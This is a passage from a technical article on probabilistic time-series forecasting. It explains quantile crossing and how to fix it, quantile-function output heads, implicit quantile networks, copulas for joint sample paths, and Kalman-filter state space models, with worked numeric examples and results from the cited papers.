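| Generalised Pareto, shape 0.5 | 207 | 547 |

In an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor with each additional unit. In a generalised Pareto tail with a positive shape parameter, it falls more slowly, like a power of the value. Training on only the levels 0.5 and 0.9 can't distinguish between these tails, because outcomes of 150 and 500 have the same effect on the gradients of both outputs when both predicted quantiles are below 150. The forecast's mean also depends on the tails, so a few quantiles do not determine it.

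### Quantile crossing

A higher quantile must never be below a lower one, but a plain quantile head can break this rule. Suppose that, for a discount of x percent, a model has learned these forecasts:

median = 100 + 8x

0.9 quantile = 130 + 5x

Suppose a model predicts the median and the 0.9 quantile of sales as linear functions of the discount. At a discount of 5%, the median is 140 and the 0.9 quantile is 155. The two are equal at 10%, and at 15% the median is 220 while the 0.9 quantile is 205. Sales would then have a 90% chance of being at most 205 and a 50% chance of being at most 220, so the probability of a value between 205 and 220 would be −40%. If discounts in the training data never exceeded 8%, this crossing did not affect the training loss.

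In a neural network, each level usually has its own weights in the last layer, so that q(τ) = w_τ · h + b_τ, where h is the backbone's summary of the past. The gap between two quantiles is then

q(0.9) − q(0.5) = (w_0.9 − w_0.5) · h + (b_0.9 − b_0.5)

and nothing keeps it positive for every possible h. The risk is greater for levels that are close together, such as 0.98 and 0.99, since a small error is enough to reverse them.

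Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007; published in *Econometrica* in 2010) distinguish two causes of quantile crossing in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*. One is estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow. The other is a model too rigid to follow the true quantiles, whose forecasts can cross even with unlimited data. The researchers regard crossing from the second cause as an obvious sign of misspecification and recommend a more flexible model.

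Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, measured how often crossing occurs in MQ-CNN with the levels 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. On five of the six datasets in their main results, the rate was between 0.05% and 1.3%. On road traffic it was 42%, but training had evidently failed there, since the median's weighted quantile loss was 1.26. This loss is twice the total quantile loss divided by the total of the actual values, so a forecast of zero everywhere would score 1. A high crossing rate can therefore be a sign of a more basic problem.

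### Sorting the quantiles

The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs. In the example with the 15% discount, the median becomes 205 and the 0.9 quantile 220. Sorting never increases the total quantile loss, whatever the outcome turns out to be. To see why, write the loss as

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ · (y − q) + max(q − y, 0)

Take two levels a < b, and suppose that their forecasts have crossed, with the value u at level a and a smaller value v at level b. Swapping u and v leaves the sum of the two max terms unchanged, because those terms do not depend on the level. The remaining terms change from

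a(y − u) + b(y − v) to a(y − v) + b(y − u)

which lowers the total by (b − a)(u − v). In the example, the saving is 0.4 × 15 = 6 for every possible outcome. If sales turn out to be 210, for instance, the total loss falls from 9.5 to 3.5. Sorting a longer list amounts to a series of such swaps, so the total can only fall.

Fakoor and colleagues prove this result for both sorting and isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the closest values that are in order. In the example, isotonic regression sets both quantiles to 212.5. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting because isotonic regression suits nearly flat curves, while quantile curves are usually steep. In a simulation modelled on their earnings data, sorting was clearly more accurate.

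The guarantee applies to the equally weighted sum of the losses over all levels, so the loss at a single level can still rise. If sales turn out to be 220, the unsorted median was exactly right, and sorting raises its loss from 0 to 7.5 while lowering the loss at level 0.9 from 13.5 to 0. A modeller who weights some levels more than others could therefore do worse by sorting.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also compare the forecasts with the true quantiles instead of the outcomes. They show that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original, whatever the sample size or estimation method. If the original curve falls over some range of levels and the true curve rises throughout, the sorted curve is strictly closer by most measures of distance, including squared error.

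Sorting the quantiles does not fix the model that made them cross. At a discount of 15%, both forecasts come from lines fitted to smaller discounts, so the sorted pair may be as inaccurate as the original. Recording the crossing rate before sorting is useful because a sudden increase may mean that the network is receiving inputs unlike its training data.

Another option is to discourage the quantiles from crossing during training. Fakoor and colleagues add a penalty for crossing and also put the outputs in order inside the network, with gradients passing through that step. A penalty alone acts only on the inputs where the modeller applies it, so the quantiles can still cross on new inputs.

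### Positive increments

A network can also produce ordered quantiles by construction. The head outputs the lowest quantile directly and then the gaps between neighbouring quantiles, after passing each gap through a function that can't be negative:

q(τ₁) = w₁ · h + b₁

q(τ_k) = q(τ_{k−1}) + softplus(w_k · h + b_k) for k ≥ 2

If the lowest quantile is 80 and the two raw gaps are 25 and −3, the quantiles are 80, 105 and 105.05. This head outputs two nearly equal values where an ordinary head's quantiles would have crossed, and it needs no more parameters. However, each higher quantile is the lowest quantile plus all the gaps below it, so an error in a low gap shifts all the higher quantiles unless other gaps compensate.

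Researchers at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute use this design in PatchTST-FM, a pretrained transformer with 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, give the formula

q(τ_k) = b + (1/99) · Σ_{j=1}^{k} softplus(δ_j)

where b and the δ_j are the raw outputs for a time step. Without the division by 99, raw outputs near zero would spread the quantiles over about 69 units of the normalised data. With it, they cover about 0.7 units, a much more sensible starting point for training.

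### Spline quantile functions

Even 99 quantile levels leave gaps between them, and a recursive model such as DeepAR needs random draws from the whole distribution. Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs*, therefore had a recurrent network output the entire quantile function as a linear spline, a curve made of straight segments. Picking a level uniformly at random and reading off its value gives a draw from the forecast.

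For each time step, the network outputs the starting value of the quantile curve and the slope and width of each of its pieces, with width measured along the axis of quantile levels. A softmax makes the widths add up to 1, and a softplus keeps the slopes positive, so the curve always rises and the quantiles can't cross. The network can use many narrow pieces where the distribution has a complicated shape and a few wide ones elsewhere.

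Training minimises the CRPS, which has an exact formula for such a curve. Along one piece, let the value go from p to p′ while the cumulative probability goes from d to d′. If the piece lies below the outcome, it contributes

(p′ − p) · (d² + d·d′ + d′²) / 3

to the CRPS. If it lies above the outcome, 1 − d and 1 − d′ replace d and d′. A piece that contains the outcome splits into two there.

Suppose that a curve has two pieces, rising from 20 at level 0 to 50 at level 0.5 and then to 110 at level 1. If the outcome is 80, where the cumulative probability is 0.75, the calculation is:

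| Range of values | Cumulative probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | 0 to 0.5 | 30 × 0.25 / 3 = 2.5 |
| 50 to 80 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 × 1.1875 / 3 = 11.875 |
| 80 to 110 | 0.75 to 1 | 30 × 0.0625 / 3 = 0.625 |
| Total | | 15 |

This method is weak in the tails. The last piece is straight and ends at level 1, so the forecast has a highest possible value, here 110. The log-likelihood loss would be infinite for an outcome of 130, because the forecast gives it no density. The CRPS stays finite and grows by only one for each unit beyond 110, so training is possible but does little to make the tail accurate.

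### Incremental quantile functions

Park and colleagues, also at Amazon, instead build the quantile function on a fixed set of levels. Positive increments keep the values at those levels in order, straight lines connect them, and exponential tails extend the curve beyond the outermost levels. With τ_K as the highest trained level and τ_{K−1} as the one below it, the upper tail is

q(τ) = q(τ_K) + [q(τ_K) − q(τ_{K−1})] · log((1 − τ_K)/(1 − τ)) / log((1 − τ_{K−1})/(1 − τ_K))

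Since every part of the curve rises, a higher level never has a lower quantile. The lower tail works the same way, but it can extend below zero, so a retailer should replace negative quantiles with zero.

The accuracy of the extrapolation depends on the outermost levels. For a head with a median of 60 and a 0.9 quantile of 100, the formula gives the exponential row of the table of tails, with 214 at level 0.999. If demand is Gaussian, the correct value is 156. A head that has also learned the correct 0.99 quantile, 133, gives 166, which is much closer. Park and colleagues report that their heads behave reasonably as long as the outermost levels are below 0.1 and above 0.9, though the best choice depends on the dataset.

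A more flexible version, the incremental spline quantile function, adds adjustable spline pieces between the fixed levels and learns the steepness of the tails instead of deriving it from the last two quantiles. The tails can be exponential or generalised Pareto, and the CRPS has an exact formula in both cases. A Pareto tail needs a shape parameter below 1, because otherwise the mean and the CRPS are infinite. Extreme levels contribute little to the CRPS, so training probably gives only a weak indication of the right shape.

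Park and colleagues compared five heads on MQ-CNN. The table gives the average weighted quantile loss over the five trained levels:

| Dataset | Plain quantiles | Incremental | Incremental spline | Spline | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.198 | 0.379 | 0.129 |
| Traffic | 1.483 | 1.310 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.360 |
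| M4, daily | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| M4, weekly | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| M4, monthly | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 0.149 |

The incremental head was more accurate than plain quantiles on three datasets and less accurate on three, so guaranteeing that the quantiles stay in order reduced accuracy only slightly. The incremental head can also output any other quantile level without retraining, which took 10 to 60 minutes per run in these experiments.

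The incremental spline's striking result on Wikipedia is probably an error. Each figure is the average of four runs, and the reported standard deviation is about 1.7 times the average at every level, which is the ratio that one real score and three zeros would produce. A loss of zero is not credible on such data, so three of the runs may have failed. The remaining run would then have scored about 0.20, worse than plain quantiles. On the traffic data, both heads without adjustable pieces failed to train properly, and the Gaussian did best.

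The incremental head had a lower loss than the spline on five of the six datasets at level 0.995, which tests the tails because it is beyond the highest trained level. The largest difference was on electricity, where the incremental head's loss was 0.009 and the spline's was 0.457. The incremental head had a lower loss than the Gaussian on only three datasets. Park and colleagues attribute the spline's poor results to its lack of tail extrapolation and to its many free pieces, which are hard to fit. The spline head may not be the only cause, since a recurrent network with the same kind of spline did far better on similar electricity data in the experiments described next.

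### Implicit quantile networks

An implicit quantile network takes the quantile level τ as an input and has a single output, q(h, τ), for each time step. To get the 0.9 quantile, a user sets τ to 0.9. *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021), by Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues at the fashion retailer Zalando, brought this idea from reinforcement learning to forecasting. Its model, IQN-RNN, combines an implicit quantile network with a recurrent network.

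The head first turns the level τ into 64 numbers, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. The terms with larger i change quickly with τ, which makes it easier for the network to respond differently to nearby levels. A learned layer converts the 64 numbers into a vector φ(τ) of the same length as the recurrent state h. The head then multiplies each element of h by the corresponding element of 1 + φ(τ), and a small feed-forward network turns the result into the forecast.

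Training draws a random quantile level uniformly between 0 and 1 for each observation and applies the quantile loss at that level. On average, this loss is half the CRPS, so the network learns the whole distribution without a grid of levels or an exact formula.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the output rises with τ. Gouttes and colleagues avoid misordered quantiles by using the network only to generate samples. The model generates 100 sample paths recursively, as DeepAR does, but draws each value by feeding the network a random τ. Sorting the sampled values then gives quantiles in the right order. For a single step, this is the sorting procedure of Chernozhukov and colleagues, who describe it as sampling from the estimated quantile curve and taking the quantiles of the sample.

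The network has no separate formula for the tails and gets little training there, since only one training level in a hundred lies above 0.99 and one in a thousand above 0.999. A modeller who needs extreme quantiles could draw high levels more often during training. The cosines are bounded and continuous in τ, so for any given past the forecast has a highest possible value, as with a spline.

Gouttes and colleagues compared their output head with two others, using the same recurrent network and settings for all three. The interval score adds the width of the 95% interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it, so lower values are better.

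| Dataset | Measure | Implicit quantile | Spline, 50 pieces | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | CRPS | 0.060 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Electricity | Interval score | 8.74 | 8.66 | 6.79 |
| Traffic | CRPS | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| Traffic | Interval score | 7.11 | 8.40 | 8.03 |
| Wikipedia page views | CRPS | 0.207 | 0.283 | 0.235 |
| Wikipedia page views | Interval score | 19.61 | 23.71 | 23.77 |

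The implicit head had the lowest CRPS on all three datasets. On electricity its lead over the Student's t was only 3%, and its interval score was clearly worse, which suggests the t distribution described the outer parts of the forecast better. All the networks trained for just ten epochs with untuned settings, so small differences are weak evidence that one head is better than another. On artificial data with three separate peaks, the implicit head beat the spline by only 0.5% in CRPS and 6% in interval score.

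Page views are counts, so the researchers also tried a negative binomial on the Wikipedia data. Its CRPS was 0.452, almost twice that of the Student's t, so a distribution can evidently suit the type of data and still have the wrong shape.

In September 2026, *Aurora-X* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the implicit head at a much larger scale, in a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. The model is trained on 100 random quantile levels for each patch of 48 time steps. Its backbone processes the series once, and the head then computes any requested levels for all future patches in parallel. Aurora-X therefore does not need to generate sample paths, but it also loses the protection against crossing that sampling gave IQN-RNN. Its training has no explicit constraint against crossing, so the predicted values for several levels may be out of order and need sorting.

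The evidence that this head improves the distribution is still thin. Wu and colleagues compared it with fixed quantiles, flow matching and a mixture on the same backbone, but only on the errors of the median forecast. On GIFT-Eval, the complete model had a weighted quantile loss of 0.4665 relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the last season. TiRex-2, another pretrained model, scored 0.4669, and a version of Toto 2.0 with fixed quantiles, fine-tuned on the benchmark, scored 0.4634. Wu and colleagues used feedback from the benchmark to choose the time resolution for each dataset, which could easily account for the lead of 0.0004 over TiRex-2.

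## Forecasting whole trajectories, not only separate time steps

Suppose that a shop restocks every two days. Demand on each day is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and a model has learned both daily distributions perfectly. These two distributions do not determine the distribution of the two-day total, whose variance also depends on the correlation ρ between the days:

Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = 10² + 10² + 2ρ · 10 · 10

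The 0.9 quantile of the total lies 18.1 above its mean if the days are independent and 24.3 above if their correlation is 0.8. Adding the two daily 0.9 quantiles puts it 25.6 above the mean, which is correct only if the days are perfectly correlated. A shop that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.8 runs out in 17% of periods instead of the intended 10%. If the days are independent, a shop that adds the quantiles runs out in only 3.5% of periods and holds more stock than its costs justify.

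The gap widens as the horizon grows. If the correlation between days is multiplied by 0.8 for each day of separation, the 0.9 quantile of the total over seven such days is 71.8 above the mean. If the days were independent, it would be only 33.9 above the mean.

Assuming independence does not always make a forecast too narrow. The table gives 0.9 quantiles for the two-day example, measured from the mean:

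| Quantity | Independent days | Correlation 0.8 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the two days | 18.1 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| Larger of the two days | 16.3 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Rise from the first day to the second | 18.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

When demand is positively correlated, independence understates extreme totals but overstates peaks and sudden changes. No single safety margin can correct for both.

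### Decisions that need the whole path

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, sort forecasting tasks by the kind of forecast they require. Marginals are enough for an interval at each separate step, and for the expected total, since means add up whatever the dependence. Many other decisions need a joint distribution:

- **Stock over a lead time.** If a supplier takes four weeks to deliver, the retailer needs the distribution of total demand over those weeks.
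- **Peak load.** Suppose that load has a 10% chance of exceeding a line's capacity in each hour of a day. The chance of at least one overload is 92% if the hours are independent and 10% if they move in perfect step.
- **Ramps.** A grid operator who must keep fast-starting plants ready needs the distribution of changes between nearby hours.
- **Threshold crossings.** A maintenance engineer wants to know when a machine's vibration will first exceed its safety limit.
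- **Bands.** An engineer may want a range that contains the whole of the next day's load with 95% probability. If the hours are independent, 24 separate 95% intervals all hold on only 29% of days.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that the marginals alone are not enough to answer such questions. One joint distribution can give both steps the same quantile level, while another with the same marginals pairs each level u at the first step with 1 − u at the second. In the shop's case, the second distribution makes the total constant.

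The user can compute the peak or the crossing time on each sample path, as with the total. To build a band that contains 95% of the paths at every step, the user finds each path's largest deviation from the median, measured in units of the spread at that step. The band then extends above and below the median by the 0.95 quantile of these deviations, multiplied by the spread at each step.

Optimisation software can also use the paths as scenarios. Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming*, planned the production of several items over many periods. They measured how far each plan's cost exceeded the cost with perfect foresight. On average, plans that used DeepAR's forecasts did 16% better on this measure than plans that used a first-order autoregressive model. Both models produce joint paths, so the gain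 reflects better forecasts in general rather than the value of modelling dependence.

### Recursive and direct forecasting

The probability of a path is a product of one-step probabilities:

p(y₁, …, y_H | past) = p(y₁ | past) · p(y₂ | past, y₁) · … · p(y_H | past, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

A recursive model such as DeepAR learns the distribution of the next value given the past and applies it repeatedly to generate a path. If its one-step forecasts are right, its paths also have the right dependence between time steps. Each path requires one pass through the network per step, so 100 paths over 28 steps take 2,800 passes.

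A direct model needs only one pass, but it usually outputs a separate distribution or set of quantiles for each step, without specifying how values at different steps depend on each other.

Recursion can also magnify small errors. Suppose a series keeps 90% of its deviation from the mean at each step, but a model estimates 95%. Starting from 100 above the mean, the model's forecast is 5 too high after one step and 25 too high after ten. A direct model that learned the ten-step relationship from the data avoids this.

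The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from feeding sampled values back into the model, and Wen and colleagues found no particular disadvantage for a recursive model at long horizons. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared the recursive model DeepAR with the direct model MQ-CNN. On hourly electricity use, DeepAR had the lower quantile loss one step ahead (0.027 against 0.042) but the higher loss 20 steps ahead (0.089 against 0.062). Monthly series from the M4 competition showed a similar reversal. On daily M4 series, MQ-CNN already had the lower loss at the first step, so accumulated error cannot fully explain its advantage there.

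### The shuffling test

To test whether the dependence between time steps in a model's sampled paths is useful, a researcher can shuffle the values between paths, separately at each time step. The marginals stay the same, but a high value in one week no longer tends to come with a high value in the next.

Salinas and colleagues shuffled DeepAR's forecasts for 39,700 Amazon products in this way. Shuffling necessarily left the forecasts for single weeks unchanged, but for nine-week totals it worsened the calibration and raised the normalised quantile loss at level 0.9 by 10%. DeepAR had therefore learned dependence between weeks, although its training loss scored only one step at a time.

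*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a pretrained model that generates whole paths by flow matching. It used 94 forecasting tasks and combined six path scores, including ones for the total, the maximum and the first crossing of a threshold. Pairing the values at random raised the combined loss by about 19%. Pairing them according to a simple correlation estimated from each series' history raised it by only about 5%, so this correlation captured most of the useful dependence.

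### The energy score

The energy score extends the CRPS from a single value to a whole path. With X and X′ as independent paths from the forecast F, and y as the observed path,

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all steps. The energy score is strictly proper, provided that the expected distances are finite.

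In practice, the energy score is only weakly sensitive to errors in the dependence between time steps. In the two-day example with a true correlation of 0.8, the true distribution has an expected energy score of 8.43. A forecast with the right marginals but no correlation scores 8.68, which is 2.9% worse. By contrast, its expected CRPS for the change between the two days is 23% worse than that of the true distribution.

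The variogram score reacts more strongly, because it compares the observed differences between time steps with the forecast ones:

VS(F, y) = Σ_{s,t} (|y_s − y_t|^½ − E|X_s − X_t|^½)²

This score ignores the level of the path, since adding 50 to every forecast value leaves it unchanged. It can therefore only supplement a score that depends on the level.

*Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares independent and correlated pairing of samples over time on 14 tasks with three pretrained models, holding the marginal samples fixed. Correlated pairing improved the variogram score over time by about 22% but the energy score by less than 3%. A modeller who looked only at the energy score might conclude that dependence hardly matters, so it is safer to also score the quantity behind the decision, such as the lead-time total.

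### A quantile function for the whole path

Kan and colleagues built a direct model, MQF², that outputs a joint distribution. An ordinary quantile function turns one uniform random number into a draw from the forecast, and it never decreases. MQF² turns a list of H random numbers into a path of H steps. Here the counterpart of "never decreases" is that the function q must be the gradient of a convex function, which implies

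(q(a) − q(b)) · (a − b) ≥ 0 for any two inputs a and b

A quadratic function gives the simplest case. For two steps with standard deviation 10 and correlation 0.8, let a₁ and a₂ be independent standard normal draws and take

G(a₁, a₂) = 4.47a₁² + 4.47a₁a₂ + 4.47a₂²

The derivatives of G give the path, measured from the mean:

y₁ = 8.94a₁ + 4.47a₂

y₂ = 4.47a₁ + 8.94a₂

Each draw affects both steps, which creates the correlation. MQF² replaces the quadratic with a neural network that is convex in the random numbers, so the distribution need not be Gaussian. To ensure this convexity, certain weights must be non-negative and the activation functions must be convex and non-decreasing. The network doesn't have to be convex in the summary of the past, which comes from a DeepAR-style recurrent backbone.

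Kan and colleagues trained the model with either the energy score or the log-likelihood. With the energy score, the network generates paths and the loss compares them with the observed one. With the log-likelihood, the network is instead a normalising flow that maps observed paths to Gaussian noise. Generating a path then requires inverting the network by solving a small optimisation problem for each draw.

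The table gives the CRPS of the total over the whole horizon, averaged over three training runs:

| Dataset | MQ-CNN | DeepAR | MQF², energy score | MQF², likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2,324 | 3,060 | 1,724 | 2,333 |
| Traffic | 0.419 | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| M4, daily | 3,090 | 3,186 | 1,752 | 1,786 |
| M4, monthly | 9,197 | 7,337 | 7,366 | 8,235 |
| M4, yearly | 3,754 | 3,749 | 3,649 | 3,784 |

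MQF² trained with the energy score was the best on four datasets and nearly tied with DeepAR on the fifth. Part of its lead comes from better marginals, since it also had the lowest quantile loss for separate steps on daily M4 data. MQ-CNN's result on traffic is due more to failed training than to ignoring dependence between steps. On electricity, MQ-CNN forecast the total better than DeepAR even though it treated the steps as independent, so a joint model does not guarantee good forecasts of totals.

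A test on artificial data isolates the dependence between time steps better. Kan and colleagues generated 500 series of 24 steps with a known, partly periodic correlation matrix, then compared that matrix with the correlations in 200 paths from each model. MQ-CNN's paths had almost no correlation between steps, DeepAR's came reasonably close to the true correlations, and MQF²'s came closest.

MQF² provides the quantiles of a single step only through sampling, and it does not handle count data. It also gives no direct way to update the rest of a path once the first steps are known, whereas a recursive model does this naturally.

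### Joining separate forecasts with a copula

A copula is a joint distribution of quantile levels. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution splits into its marginals and a copula, so a modeller can keep the marginals of a direct model and add the dependence afterwards. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, do this with a Gaussian copula and a single number ρ, the correlation between consecutive values in the series' history:

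1. Draw z₁ from a standard normal distribution, and then set z_{k+1} = ρz_k + √(1 − ρ²) · ε for each later step, with a fresh standard normal ε each time.
2. Convert each z_k to a quantile level, u_k = Φ(z_k).
3. Read off the forecast for step k at level u_k.

Suppose ρ is 0.8, z₁ is 1.28 and the next ε is −0.5. Then z₂ is 0.72, and the path takes the 0.90 quantile at the first step and roughly the 0.77 quantile at the second. The forecast distributions can have any shape, because only the z values are Gaussian. Since a draw can fall at any quantile level, the method needs a full quantile function. Baron and colleagues interpolate between the model's quantiles and add the exponential tails that Park and colleagues proposed.

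The network runs only once, however many paths the user wants. In a test on daily M4 data with ten paths per series, this was faster than recursive sampling with three pretrained models: 3.7 times as fast with Chronos-Bolt, 72 times with TiRex and 100 times with TimesFM. The copula paths had similar or better variogram scores and, at longer horizons, a better CRPS. Baron and colleagues attribute the better CRPS to errors accumulating in the recursive paths. However, these models had learned to forecast many steps at once, so recursion may suit them less well than it suits DeepAR.

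Yao and colleagues compared several copulas on their 94 tasks. The figures show how much lower the combined path loss was than that of a seasonal naive forecast, using the better of two treatments of the tails:

| Quantile levels along a path | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Identical at every step | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Correlated, with ρ from the history | 52.7% | 54.5% |

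Using the same level at every step, which assumes perfect dependence, did worse than assuming independence, so it is not a cautious default. More elaborate copulas did not beat the one with a single ρ. The larger PathFM model, which learns dependence directly, reached 54.6%, statistically indistinguishable from TimesFM-3 with the single-ρ copula. PathFM did clearly better when both models received only 64 past values, too few to estimate ρ reliably.

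It is somewhat surprising that this copula works well, because it uses the wrong correlation. Generating a path requires the correlation between forecast errors, but ρ measures the correlation between raw values. A series with a strong, fully predictable season has a high ρ even if its forecast errors are independent. A single number also can't describe the error correlations of a random walk, which are 0.71 between one and two steps ahead and 0.95 between ten and eleven. Choi and colleagues found that a fixed high value of ρ recovered much of the gain from estimating it, so perhaps any substantial positive correlation is enough to get most of the improvement in these scores.

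For some data, a Gaussian copula also underestimates how often extremes occur together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest a Student's t copula when extreme values tend to come in runs. All these methods assume that past dependence will continue, and this assumption can fail when the series changes suddenly.

### Training with correlated errors

DeepAR's training loss treats the one-step errors as independent given the past. But if the network fails to account for something, such as a long promotion, it may forecast too low for several steps in a row. In *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Zheng, Choi and Sun (2024) found such a correlation between consecutive errors in DeepAR's forecasts of hourly M4 series.

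Their method trains on groups of D consecutive one-step forecasts and gives each group a joint Gaussian likelihood. The usual head outputs each mean and standard deviation. A small extra network outputs the weights for averaging four fixed matrices into the correlation matrix of the standardised errors. One of the four is the identity, which represents independent errors. In the other three, the correlation between steps i and j is exp(−(i − j)²/l²), with l equal to 1, 2 or 3. The weights change over time, so errors can be more strongly correlated in the afternoon than in the early morning.

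When forecasting, the model uses its recent errors to correct the next step:

new mean = μ + σ · c C⁻¹ e

new variance = σ² · (1 − c C⁻¹ cᵀ)

Here e contains the recent standardised errors, C contains the correlations among them, and c contains their correlations with the next error. Suppose the model uses one past error, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the last outcome was two standard deviations above its predicted mean. The next predicted mean rises by one standard deviation, and the next standard deviation shrinks by 13%. Each draw supplies a new error for the following step, so the correction continues along the path.

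On nine datasets, the method lowered the CRPS by 8.8% on average for DeepAR and 9.8% for a transformer. The reductions ranged from zero on daily Uber data to 26% for the transformer on quarterly economic series. For DeepAR, the quantile loss fell by 12.4% at level 0.9 and 7.4% at the median.

These scores measure each time step separately, so they are not direct evidence that forecasts of totals or peaks improved. The networks received a history only as long as the horizon, for example 24 hours for traffic. A longer history might have removed some of the correlation by itself, so it is worth checking a model's errors for correlation before adding this method. The three kernels can represent only positive correlation.

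### Long horizons in pretrained models

Pretrained models have largely moved from sampling paths to predicting quantiles. The original Chronos sampled paths recursively, whereas Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 output quantiles for many steps at once. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that the newer models' developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts, but the user now has to specify how the time steps depend on one another.

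Toto changed in the same way. Toto 1.0 sampled one block of values after another, while Toto 2.0 fills the whole horizon with blank patches of 32 steps and forecasts them all in one pass. Khwaja and colleagues trained it for this by hiding runs of up to 16 patches. They found that single-pass forecasts on artificial signals were generally stable up to about 768 steps. For longer horizons, the model forecasts one block, feeds the medians back in as if they were observations, and then forecasts the next block.

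Inserting the median discards the uncertainty about the block. Suppose that a series is a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 10, and that a model with perfect forecasts works in blocks of 64 steps. The half-width of its 80% interval should be:

| Step | Correct | After median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 103 | 103 |
| 65 | 103 | 13 |
| 128 | 145 | 103 |

At step 65, the model treats the median at step 64 as a known value, so the interval shrinks to an eighth of its correct width. A trained network might partly compensate if it has learned that unusually smooth inputs are unreliable, but the procedure doesn't ensure this. Khwaja and colleagues tested forecasts of up to 8,192 steps by their correlation with the true signal, which doesn't measure interval widths.

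The median also loses the variability of the series. If half of the possible paths go up and half go down, the median may follow neither. Yao and colleagues continued forecasts of 135 chaotic systems for 4,096 steps by feeding models their own output, either single-number forecasts or sampled paths. On the Lorenz system, Chronos-2 and PANDA (a pretrained model for chaotic systems) used single-number forecasts and lost their variability within 256 steps, while PathFM's sampled path kept oscillating between the system's two lobes. Across all systems, the distance between the frequency content of the forecast and real series was 0.06 for PathFM, 0.15 for the original Chronos, which also continued sampled paths, 0.20 for PANDA and 0.27 for Chronos-2. The models differ in many other ways, so the type of feedback explains only part of the gap.

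Feeding the median back into the model can be reasonable for a point forecast, and Yao and colleagues did this when they measured point accuracy. A user who needs intervals or totals beyond one block should continue several sampled paths separately. With a quantile model, a copula can supply the paths within each block, but every further block then requires one model pass per path. PathFM generates complete paths directly, and its smaller version produced 32 of them in 52 milliseconds on one graphics processor. PathFM's marginals still need checking, since the larger version's 90% intervals contained only 86.5% of outcomes.

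## Letting a network set the parameters of a state space model

A state space model specifies how uncertainty carries over from one time step to the next, so a forecaster who uses one doesn't need a copula. The model assumes that a hidden state, such as the underlying level of a product's sales, drifts over time, and that each observation is the state plus noise. Rangapuram and colleagues trained one network to set the parameters of such models for many series together.

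### The Kalman filter

The linear Gaussian state space model has two equations:

l_t = F · l_{t−1} + w_t, with w_t ~ N(0, Q)

y_t = a · l_t + v_t, with v_t ~ N(0, R)

The state l_t is a list of numbers, for example a level, a trend and seven day-of-week effects. The matrix F describes how the state changes without randomness, and the innovation w_t adds a random change to the state. The vector a combines the parts of the state into an expected observation, and v_t adds noise to it. An innovation affects all later observations, whereas observation noise affects only one.

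In the simplest case the state is a single level and F and a are both 1. Nobody observes the level directly, so the forecaster keeps a distribution over it and revises that distribution after each observation. The Kalman filter is the exact procedure for doing so. Suppose that the forecast for this week's level has mean 100 and variance 16, that the observation noise has variance 9, and that the shop sells 110 units:

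1. Before the sales arrive, their predictive distribution has mean 100 and variance 16 + 9 = 25.
2. The gain, the share of the forecast error that the filter attributes to the level, is 16/25 = 0.64.
3. The updated level is 100 + 0.64 × (110 − 100) = 106.4.
4. The updated variance of the level is (1 − 0.64) × 16 = 5.76.

With a noise variance of 144 instead of 9, the gain would be only 0.1 and the level would rise to 101.

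To forecast, the filter repeats the prediction step without the update step. If the innovation variance is 4, next week's level has variance 5.76 + 4 = 9.76, and next week's sales have variance 9.76 + 9 = 18.76. Each further week adds 4 to both variances.

| Weeks ahead | Variance of the level | Variance of sales | 80% interval for sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.76 | 18.76 | 100.8 to 112.0 |
| 2 | 13.76 | 22.76 | 100.3 to 112.5 |
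| 5 | 25.76 | 34.76 | 98.8 to 114.0 |
| 10 | 45.76 | 54.76 | 96.9 to 115.9 |

The model also gives the dependence between weeks. Uncertainty about next week's level affects sales in both of the next two weeks, so their covariance is 9.76. The 0.9 quantile of the two-week total is 10.0 above its mean, compared with 8.3 if the weeks were independent.

The filter gives the likelihood as well. At each step it produces a forecast error e_t and a predictive variance r_t, here 10 and 25. The log-likelihood loss of the whole series, which *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation for State-Space Models Using the Non-Gaussian Filter* (2026) derives from these one-step forecasts, is

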